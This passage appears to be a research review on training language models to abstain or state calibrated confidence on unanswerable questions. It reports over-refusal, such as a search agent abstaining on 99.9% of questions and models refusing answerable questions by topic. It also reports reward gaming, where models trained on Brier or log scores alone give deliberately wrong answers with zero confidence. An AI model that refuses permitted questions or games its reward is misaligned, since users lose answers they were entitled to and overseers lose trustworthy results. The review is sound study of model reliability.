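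The second term captures whether token scores are high or low, which a flat distribution does not show. The softmax is uniform whether every token scores 5 or every token scores −5, so the first term is the same in both cases. The second term is about 5 per token in the first case and 0.007 in the second, so it trains the reader to treat no position as an answer, rather than all positions as equally good.

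The new loss helped with unfamiliar kinds of unanswerable question. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 correctly abstained on 47.3% of a set that pairs questions with retrieved passages that don't answer them. With the new loss this rose to 61.7%, while F1 on answerable SQuAD questions fell from 83.3 to 80.7. But the loss did not help against the attacks, which lowered performance by 41.3 points with the loss and 40.7 without it.

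Tran and Kretchmar solved most of that problem by adding a second, artificial answer to the passage for about a fifth of the answerable questions, so that the model could no longer rely on there being only one possible answer. The loss under attack shrank to 13.2 points, but F1 on ordinary answerable questions fell further, to 78.4.

Abstention also transferred poorly in the other direction. Models trained in the usual way on the retrieved kind of unanswerable question abstained on only 27.4% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. The new loss and data raised this to 34.1%. Shinoda and colleagues similarly found that when the confidence penalty lowered confidence on one kind of damage, the effect often failed to carry over to another.

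### The hallucination tax

Large language models can write "I don't know" without any change to their design, but their training may discourage it. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. If only correct answers earn a reward, guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The researchers call this loss of refusals the hallucination tax.

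Their remedy is to mix unanswerable problems into the training. They started with about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrite them in one of five ways:

- deleting a necessary condition
- making a condition vague, as when "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" becomes "the set of some positive integers"
- adding a condition that conflicts with reality
- asking about something the problem never mentions
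- deleting the question itself

In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The answer is 7, from the numbers 1 to 69. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no single answer, because the numbers could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. On this version, a model trained in the ordinary way answered 37, based on an unsupported assumption that there were 18 numbers. A model trained with the mixture identified that several sets fit and replied "I don't know".

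Two of the researchers checked by hand 300 problems that o3-mini had rewritten to be unanswerable, and judged that 86.93% of them were. The figure for GPT-4o's rewrites was only 66.78%. Even with o3-mini, about one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems may therefore reward the model for refusing a problem it could solve. The checking was difficult, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences.

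The reward is 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem, 1 for refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Each problem comes with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model doesn't know the answer.

This reward can favour refusing hard problems that do have answers. Let *u* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and *c* the model's chance of being right if the problem is answerable. Answering scores $(1-u)c$ on average and refusing scores *u*. If a tenth of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing scores higher whenever *c* is below about 11%. If half are unanswerable, refusing scores at least as well as answering, however skilled the model is. A model therefore needs evidence about which problems are answerable to score much higher than it would by refusing everything. Developers can change this balance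 by tying the penalty for errors to a confidence threshold.

Song and colleagues trained four models, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The table shows each model's results, as percentages, after ordinary training and after training with this mixture. The first three columns are refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last two are accuracy on answerable ones.

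| Model | Rewritten problems | Word problems | SelfAware | GSM8K | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

People labelled the word problems. SelfAware contains factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. GSM8K contains school mathematics, and AMC23 contains competition mathematics.

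It is hard to tell whether learning to abstain caused the drop in accuracy on AMC23. The benchmark has only 40 questions, so Qwen2.5-7B's eight-point drop amounts to about three questions, although the scores are averages over eight runs. The small Qwen2.5-Math model lost ten points even though it hardly learned to abstain. On MATH-500, a larger set, the accuracy of all three Qwen models stayed the same.

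Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy on answerable ones more clearly. When unanswerable problems made up half the training data, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama's fell from about 36% to 25%. The small Qwen2.5-Math model learned to refuse only when the share reached 30%, so 10% isn't enough for every model.

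### Judgement or habit

Song and colleagues conclude from the SelfAware results that their models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge rather than just surface cues. Refusals did carry over from mathematics to factual questions. But the researchers used only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions, on which a model that refuses everything scores 100%.

Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems and still solved 88% of GSM8K, so it did not learn to refuse all mathematics problems. No similar check shows whether models still answer factual questions that have answers. Every answerable question in the training data was a mathematics problem, so a model could have learned to refuse any question that didn't look like one it could calculate.

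Other results show that a high refusal rate on SelfAware doesn't require much judgement. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) tested a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with no special training in abstention, and it refused 82.3% of the SelfAware questions. On the paper's own broader test, the model refused 18.8% of the answerable questions but only 9.4% of the unanswerable ones, so it was twice as likely to refuse when there was an answer. SelfAware questions, such as those about aliens, may be easy to recognise by topic.

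Testing Song and colleagues' models on answerable factual questions with similar wording, such as where all of Italy's active volcanoes are, would show whether they can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The most useful questions would be those each model answered correctly before the training. If Qwen2.5-7B refused 5% of them, its 94% on SelfAware would reflect that ability, but if it refused 80%, the 94% would mostly reflect a tendency to refuse questions worded that way. The test should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, which the accuracy figures for mathematics don't do.

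Newer tests include the necessary pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% are unanswerable, so a model that always abstains is wrong more than half the time. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) controls the wording more tightly by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with another wrong answer in its place. Abstaining is correct only in the second version, and a model can't identify that version from the wording of the question alone.

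### Naming what is missing

A model that has learned to refuse indiscriminately should struggle to identify what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* rewards the model for identifying it. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it then correctly names the missing information. For the Korea passage, it would need to point out that the text doesn't give the date the war ended. A small language model judges the explanation by comparing it with a reference. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. Following the required format earns another point.

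The penalty of −1 discourages refusal much more than Song and colleagues' reward does. Suppose a model would be right half the time if a question were answerable. Under their reward, it should refuse when its estimated probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds one-third. With the −1 penalty, that threshold rises to 60%, or to 83% if the model can't name what is missing.

Zhai and colleagues first trained the three-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 4,600 worked examples written by another model. They then used reinforcement learning with Song and colleagues' problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. These are the results on their own test, in percent:

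| Model | Right, answerable | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable | Named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Trained without a penalty for false refusals | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

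The full method gave a correct explanation for about four-fifths of its refusals on unanswerable questions, which is better evidence of judgement than a refusal rate. Most of this ability developed before the reward for explanations had any effect. The model still named the missing information 50.2% of the time without that reward, but only 8.5% without the imitation stage.

The model trained without unanswerable questions answered 67.5% correctly and almost never refused. The full method was about ten points less accurate and refused 20 percentage points more of the answerable questions. If nothing else changed, roughly half of those extra refusals replaced correct answers. Zhai and colleagues say that the method preserves performance on answerable questions because accuracy rose by 8.4 points over the original model, but the model trained without unanswerable questions is the fairer comparison.

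Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, achieved much of the gain without any training. The original model could apparently distinguish many of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones, but its answers seldom showed this. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) likewise reports that a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. It is therefore easy to change how readily a model abstains, but harder to limit abstention to the right questions.

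### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can check whether a model detected that information was missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models often detect the gap but answer anyway. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model detected the missing information in 45.3% of unanswerable questions but abstained on only 18.6%. For a larger Qwen model, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. In most cases where they detected the gap, both models filled it with an assumption.

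The Judge-Then-Solve method makes the model write a verdict on whether a problem is answerable before solving it. In one example, Jenny gives away a third of a pizza and then a quarter of it, and eats two slices. The question is how many slices remain. The model lists the given facts, notes that the total number of slices is missing, and writes "unanswerable". It must then stop reasoning and abstain.

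The reward has four parts:

- 1 for following this format
- 1 if the model's final response agrees with its verdict
- 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, and −1 for a false refusal
- up to 0.1 either way for length, which applies only to failures and favours shorter responses on unanswerable questions and longer ones on answerable questions

The model can earn or lose the third part only if it has satisfied the first two.

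| Model and method | Detected the gap | Abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek, third reward only | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen, original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Qwen, third reward only | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

After this training, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they detected a gap, largely because the format requires the model to stop once it writes "unanswerable". Detection is now the method's main limit. The Qwen model still missed 27% of the gaps, and it did about as well at detection (72.8%) without this training when it was instructed to check for missing information. With that instruction, its abstention rate was 65.8%, but it refused only 1.2% of answerable questions, compared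 with 5.3% after Judge-Then-Solve, so a developer might reasonably prefer the instruction.

Judge-Then-Solve also increased uncertainty without a confidence penalty. On unanswerable questions, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities rose from 0.36 in the original model to 0.63, with the highest values around words about the missing information. Part of the increase may come from shorter responses. Average length fell from over 2,600 tokens to about 350, which removed long stretches of routine calculation where the next token is easy to predict.

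### Search agents that stop trying

A search agent is a model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and searches again until it is ready to answer. Abstaining takes far less work than a successful search, so a reward for abstention can teach the agent to give up.

Even a small reward for abstaining can teach a model to abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.05 for abstaining. The model abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. The training method probably contributes to this. It compares several attempts at the same question and rescales their rewards, so if every other attempt scores 0, an abstention worth 0.05 is reinforced as strongly as a correct answer worth 1.

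Adding unanswerable questions had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the training data, the agent abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. But when the agent had first learned to search by imitating a stronger model, it abstained on only 1.8% of questions after training on the same mixture. Song and colleagues' result with a 10% mixture therefore may not hold for other tasks.

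Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. They measure the model's success rate *p* on the question before this stage of training, and the base reward is

$$R = 1 - \max(p,\, 0.05)^{\gamma}.$$

The setting γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. Answering becomes the better choice at a success rate of about 25%, compared with 50% when γ is 1. To guard against collapse, a second adjustment lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than its success rates would predict and raises it if the model abstains less often.

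For the agent that first learned by imitation, reliability (the share of given answers that were right) rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, averaged over HotpotQA and two other multi-hop datasets. Accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, and the abstention rate rose from 1.2% to 19.2%. Only about one in eight of the new abstentions seems to have replaced a right answer. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave similar reliability (64.9%) but lower accuracy (48.8%).

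This method trains the agent to avoid likely errors more than to recognise missing evidence. The reward for abstaining depends on the question's success rate, not on what a particular search finds, so if a search for a usually easy question finds nothing useful, abstaining earns barely more than a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the agent may learn to refuse questions about minority cultures and other topics that models tend to handle badly.

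### How well current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge in which the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, published early results in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

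Scores have risen quickly since then. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with an accuracy of 67%, which implies that it answered 24% of the questions wrongly and left 9% unanswered. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now leads the ranking with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies 12% wrong and again 9% unanswered. The improvement therefore came from more correct answers, with no increase in abstention. When Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

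A low rate of wrong guesses isn't enough by itself. In the earlier ranking, a model with only about a billion parameters had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small can presumably answer few of the questions correctly, but it can still reach 1% by declining nearly all of them.

These questions test memory, and they all have answers. On questions with missing information, the models Gu and colleagues tested abstained 18.6% to 41.4% of the time. The lowest figure is for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so the range may not describe the strongest models now available.

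Models also sometimes decline less clearly than they would by saying "I don't know." *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models with and without text from a search system. Models denied the question's premise in 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions without search text, and in 13.8% with a single search. Unlike admitting a lack of information, denying the premise makes a new claim, which may be false.

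### Against the confidence penalty

Explicit abstention and the confidence penalty need similar labels, because both start from inputs that don't support an answer. Feng and colleagues produced theirs automatically by deleting words from questions. People wrote the unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0. They earned $10.50 an hour and had about seven minutes to write up to five questions per paragraph, which comes to at least 25 cents per question. Their questions were harder for models, whose best score on SQuAD 2.0 was more than 15 F1 points below the best scores on two automatically generated alternatives. *Abstain-R1* also needs a description of what each unanswerable question lacks, though a language model can write it.

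The closest comparison of transfer comes from two studies that trained RoBERTa on SQuAD and tested it on the same five other datasets. In the 2023 robustness study, adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions raised RoBERTa's average F1 from 55.5 to 57.5 when it had to choose a span. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, penalising confidence on all four kinds of damaged input lowered the average from 57.2 to 46.1. But adding unanswerable questions lowered BERT's average by 1.4 points and SpanBERT's by 2.9. The unanswerable questions were fluent and the penalised inputs were not, so the difference may have more to do with the inputs than with the choice between abstention and a flat distribution.

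How much F1 a model loses on answerable questions depends on whether it may abstain. Shinoda and colleagues' penalty left F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions almost unchanged. RoBERTa scored 91.5 on those questions after training on the older SQuAD and 84.8 after training on SQuAD 2.0, but the SQuAD 2.0 model scored 91.4 when it had to answer. The drop came from false refusals, which a developer can reduce by raising the threshold for abstaining. A language model that writes "I don't know" has no such threshold unless the developer also measures its confidence.

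These comparisons are all indirect, because none of the studies trained the same model twice on the same unanswerable inputs, once towards a uniform distribution and once towards "no answer". Tran and Kretchmar came closest, since their loss contains a term for each, but they didn't test the uniform term alone.

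## The case for rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can reward the model for stating a confidence that matches its chance of being right, whatever the input, instead of choosing which inputs it should doubt. If missing evidence makes the model's answers less reliable, its stated confidence should fall too. The reward needs a reference answer for each question, but no label for whether the text supports that answer.

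### Why the honest number earns the most

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine a reward for correctness with the Brier score. Their reward is

$$R = c - (s - c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the confidence the model states. If the answer has a true chance *q* of being right, the expected reward is

$$q\big[1-(1-s)^2\big] - (1-q)\,s^2 \;=\; 2qs - s^2 \;=\; q^2 - (s-q)^2.$$

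The subtracted term is zero only when *s* equals *q*, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. With *q* at 0.6, stating 0.6 earns an average of 0.36, while stating 0.9 or 0.3 earns 0.27. A model that states *q* earns an average of $q^2$, which grows with *q*, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

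Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of confidence, can cause the same collapse. Under that reward, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns more than an honest attempt unless the attempt has more than about a 65% chance of being right. In one test, models saw a few random draws and predicted the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time and got none right, while the one trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, where honest attempts succeed more often, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse.

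### Answering only above a threshold

A model can also learn to make the decision itself, given the level of confidence the user requires. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a threshold *t* and give $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected reward for answering is

$$q(1-t) - (1-q)\,t = q - t,$$

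so answering pays exactly when *q* exceeds *t*. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right and the user requires 0.85. A right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so answering loses 0.35 on average and the model should abstain. If the user requires only 0.4, answering gains 0.1.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such thresholds in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. There, a right answer always earns 1 and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) These are the earlier rewards divided by $1-t$, so they lead to the same decisions.

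The Brier reward is closely related to the threshold reward. Suppose a model states confidence *s*, and a program shows its answer only if *s* is at least *t*. Averaging the threshold reward over all values of *t* from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^s (c-t)\,dt = cs - \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

Doubling this gives $2cs - s^2$, which equals the Brier reward above because *c* is always 0 or 1. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives its confidence reward this way. Training with the Brier reward therefore prepares a model for users with many different thresholds, provided that something outside the model applies those thresholds.

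### When a shortcut is usually right

Suppose a model answers evidence-negative questions by picking the only country in the passage, and this is right 60% of the time. This is plausible, since a model given single HotpotQA paragraphs reached an F1 of 68.65. Accurate confidence on these questions is 0.6, but the confidence penalty pushes the model towards a uniform distribution, which gives each token in a 200-token passage a probability of 0.005. Under the Brier reward, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while 0.005 earns almost nothing.

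The Brier reward even favors keeping the shortcut. If the model would be right only 10% of the time without the cue, giving up the shortcut would lower the highest average reward it could get on these questions from 0.36 to 0.01. Calibration alone therefore doesn't prevent shortcuts, and rewarding correctness encourages any shortcut that produces more correct answers.

The reward gives the model some reason to detect missing evidence. Suppose half the questions have evidence, and the model answers 90% of those correctly and 60% of the rest. If it can't tell the two halves apart, its best policy is to state a confidence of 0.75 everywhere, which earns 0.5625 on average. If it can tell them apart, it should state 0.9 for one half and 0.6 for the other, which earns 0.585. But if its shortcut for answering without evidence is also right 90% of the time, the model gains nothing by checking the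 evidence.

Supporters of accurate confidence can reply that a confidence of 0.6 is useful because a user who requires 0.85 can reject the answer, while one who just wants the best available guess can accept it. They can also argue that shortcuts tend to fail when the source of the questions changes, so checking calibration on several sources should expose them.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, make the second argument precise. They imagine a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may rely on a cue that works differently in each, such as marks that technicians make on X-rays. They prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier calibrated in enough different domains gives such cues no weight. The proof for classification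 requires more than 2*d* domains when there are *d* unstable features. One domain isn't enough, because a classifier could be calibrated there by always stating its average accuracy.

The same test could expose the country shortcut. If the shortcut is right 60% of the time on one collection of passages and 20% on another, where passages mention several countries, no single confidence level is accurate for both. But the proof assumes a linear model and normally distributed features. A language model could learn to recognise each collection and state 60% confidence on the first and 20% on the second, while still using the shortcut on both. A cue that is right 60% of the time everywhere would also pass the test, because Wald and colleagues count a correlation as spurious only if it changes between domains.

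Some evidence suggests that testing models where a shortcut fails reveals problems that ordinary tests miss. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examines models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model with 421 million parameters was the most accurate on ordinary examples, at 96.0%. But on one kind of trap in a test designed to defeat grammatical shortcuts, that model and the only other one with under a billion parameters were right just 16% to 21% of the time, and their calibration error on the whole test rose to about 0.18. Models with at least three billion parameters avoided the failure, with calibration errors of 0.025 to 0.087.

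Those who want confidence to depend on evidence object more fundamentally that an answer can be likely to be right without evidence to support it. Someone checking an answer against a contract learns little even from a confidence of 0.95 if the model based it on its memory of similar contracts.

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) trained five language models on eight text-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that influenced it most were also strongly associated with the predicted label across the dataset. On a news-topic task, all five models had a calibration error of 0.01, yet 92% to 97% of their predictions were shortcut-based.

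Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to use more shortcuts, but their results don't consistently show this. On a hate-speech task, the models used shortcuts just as often despite calibration errors of 0.36 to 0.48. Their definition also counts "awesome" as a shortcut to labelling a review positive, although the word is good evidence of a positive review. The study does support the objection, however, because it shows that a model can be well calibrated while relying heavily on surface cues.

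### HotpotQA with paragraphs removed

Damani and colleagues tested their reward, which they call RLCR, on questions with missing evidence. Each HotpotQA question has two relevant paragraphs. They removed both from a third of the questions, one from another third, and none from the rest, while keeping the total at eight paragraphs per question. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 of these questions. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. An answer counts as right if it exactly matches the reference, even when the evidence is missing.

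For comparison, they trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They also trained a second model of the same size to estimate the chance that this model's answers were right. In the table, AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and lower is better for the Brier score and calibration error.

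| Test and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence present, ordinary | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All evidence present, ordinary with second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All evidence present, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Paragraphs removed, ordinary | 46.0% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Paragraphs removed, ordinary with second model | 46.0% | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
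| Paragraphs removed, RLCR | 44.4% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Six other datasets, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets, ordinary with second model | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The ordinary model's stated confidence was close to 1 for nearly everything, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR corrected most of this with little or no loss of accuracy. The differences in accuracy on HotpotQA are well within the margins of error, which are about three points when all the evidence is included and four when paragraphs are removed.

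The results also suggest that the 60% example describes a real problem. The published tables don't separate the questions by how many paragraphs were missing, so accuracy on the incomplete texts can only be estimated roughly. If the RLCR model was right on 62.1% of the questions with complete evidence, a third of the total, as it was in the test with all the evidence, it must have been right on about 36% of the rest to reach 44.4% overall. Those right answers could have come from memory, a single remaining paragraph or a shortcut. Whatever their source, accurate confidence on texts with missing evidence would average about 0.36, well above the level a confidence penalty is meant to produce.

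In one published example, researchers asked models for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in *Fugitive in Trieste*, after removing both relevant paragraphs. The remaining paragraphs mention his roles in French and Italian films. The RLCR model noted that the text did not directly give his nationality, answered "French" and stated a confidence of 0.4. The ordinary model answered "American", and the model before training answered "Italian" with a confidence of 0.8. A method that rewards abstention on missing evidence would favor "I don't know" here, but RLCR's reward allows a guess as long as the stated confidence is accurate.

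Calibration carried over unevenly to the six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.38 to 0.06 on TriviaQA but raised it from 0.09 to 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. Both models were right about 91% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so the ordinary model's constant near-certainty happened to be close to its actual accuracy. Judging by the RLCR figures, that model's average stated confidence was roughly 0.6 on CommonsenseQA and 0.46 on SimpleQA, where it was right only 12% of the time. Its confidence seems to have stayed too close to the middle of the scale on unfamiliar questions.

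Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the ordinary model to write an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The size of the benefit also depends on the starting model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23 and raised AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.58.

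### One model for many thresholds

The simplest way to train a model to decide whether to answer is to use a single fixed threshold. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected reward is $2q-1$, so answering is better than abstaining only when *q* is above 0.5. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of factual questions and tested it on HotpotQA with retrieved documents. Compared with a reward that treats abstentions as errors, *TruthRL* reduced wrong answers from 37.0% of questions to 14.9%, but right answers also fell, from 62.9% to 52.3%.

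Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold to 0.25 and 0.75. On the dataset used for training, abstention rose with the threshold, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. They conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they judge this by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That score also counts an abstention as 0, so the comparison favours a reward of 0. A hospital might prefer the higher threshold, but it would have to train a separate model to get it.

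Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model on many thresholds. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, picks a random *t* for each training question, states it in the prompt and applies the penalty $t/(1-t)$ to wrong answers. But the model abstained about as often whatever threshold the prompt gave, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The researchers blamed the difficulty of learning so many policies at once, and turned to rewarding stated confidence instead.

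*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and calculates an advantage for each response, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

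Most groups contain only one or two different rewards. If a share ρ of the responses gets the higher of two rewards, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

Normalizing rewards within each group can cancel the effect of the threshold. Suppose two of eight responses abstain and the other six are wrong. Each wrong answer loses 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9, but in both cases the advantages are 1.73 for abstaining and −0.58 for a wrong answer. Training therefore doesn't penalize errors more at the higher threshold. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can preserve the difference between thresholds, and these were rare.

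RLEC fixes this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the same example, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25 at a threshold of 0.5, and 6.75 and −2.25 at 0.9. This restores the signal but lets questions with high thresholds dominate training. To prevent this, He and colleagues multiply every reward by $(1-t)^b$ and raise *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer falls from 9 early in training to 0.9 by the end. The factor is the same for all responses to a question, so answering still raises the expected reward exactly when *q* exceeds *t*.

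Researchers used RLEC to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. These averages imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10 per hundred questions and right answers from 55 to 41. The threshold had little effect with Explicit Risk Thresholding, *TruthRL* or ordinary reinforcement learning.

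An accuracy of 81% is still below the 90% the prompt required. The shortfall was largest on difficult factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the model was right less than 5% of the time when it had to answer, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the requested level. The theory guarantees the requested accuracy only if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right, which this model failed to do on obscure facts.

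He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, using a program to apply the threshold to RLCR's stated confidence. They scored both with the threshold reward of Terven and colleagues, averaged over ten thresholds. Always abstaining would score 0. RLCR did better with a four-billion-parameter model (0.235 to 0.214), and RLEC did better with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.261 to 0.236). Each setting had only one training run, so we can't tell from these gaps which method is better. RLEC allows finer control, since its abstention rate changed fairly smoothly as the threshold moved in steps of 0.01, while the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1.

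RLEC trained on texts with missing paragraphs, but its reward, like RLCR's, depends on the reference answer. At a threshold of 0.5, guessing with a shortcut that is right 60% of the time still earns a positive reward on average.

### Choosing which answers to show

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers users see. Terven and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers short factual questions from memory. Their selector is a fine-tuned copy of the same model. It takes a question and a proposed answer as input, and its confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "True" and "False". They trained it on 8,000 labelled answers to TriviaQA questions and calibrated it on another 500.

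The baseline was the original model's own "True" or "False" judgement, calibrated on the same 500 questions. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the extra coverage came at the higher threshold, where the baseline showed two of 2,000 answers. The selector showed about 21% of the 2,000, with an error rate of 11.3%, below the 15% the threshold allows.

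The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the baseline did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but its average threshold reward was −0.012, below the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.85, about 34% of the answers it showed were wrong. The researchers had calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA, so answers with the same confidence were less likely to be right on NQ-Open. Wald and colleagues describe this weakness of calibrating on one domain.

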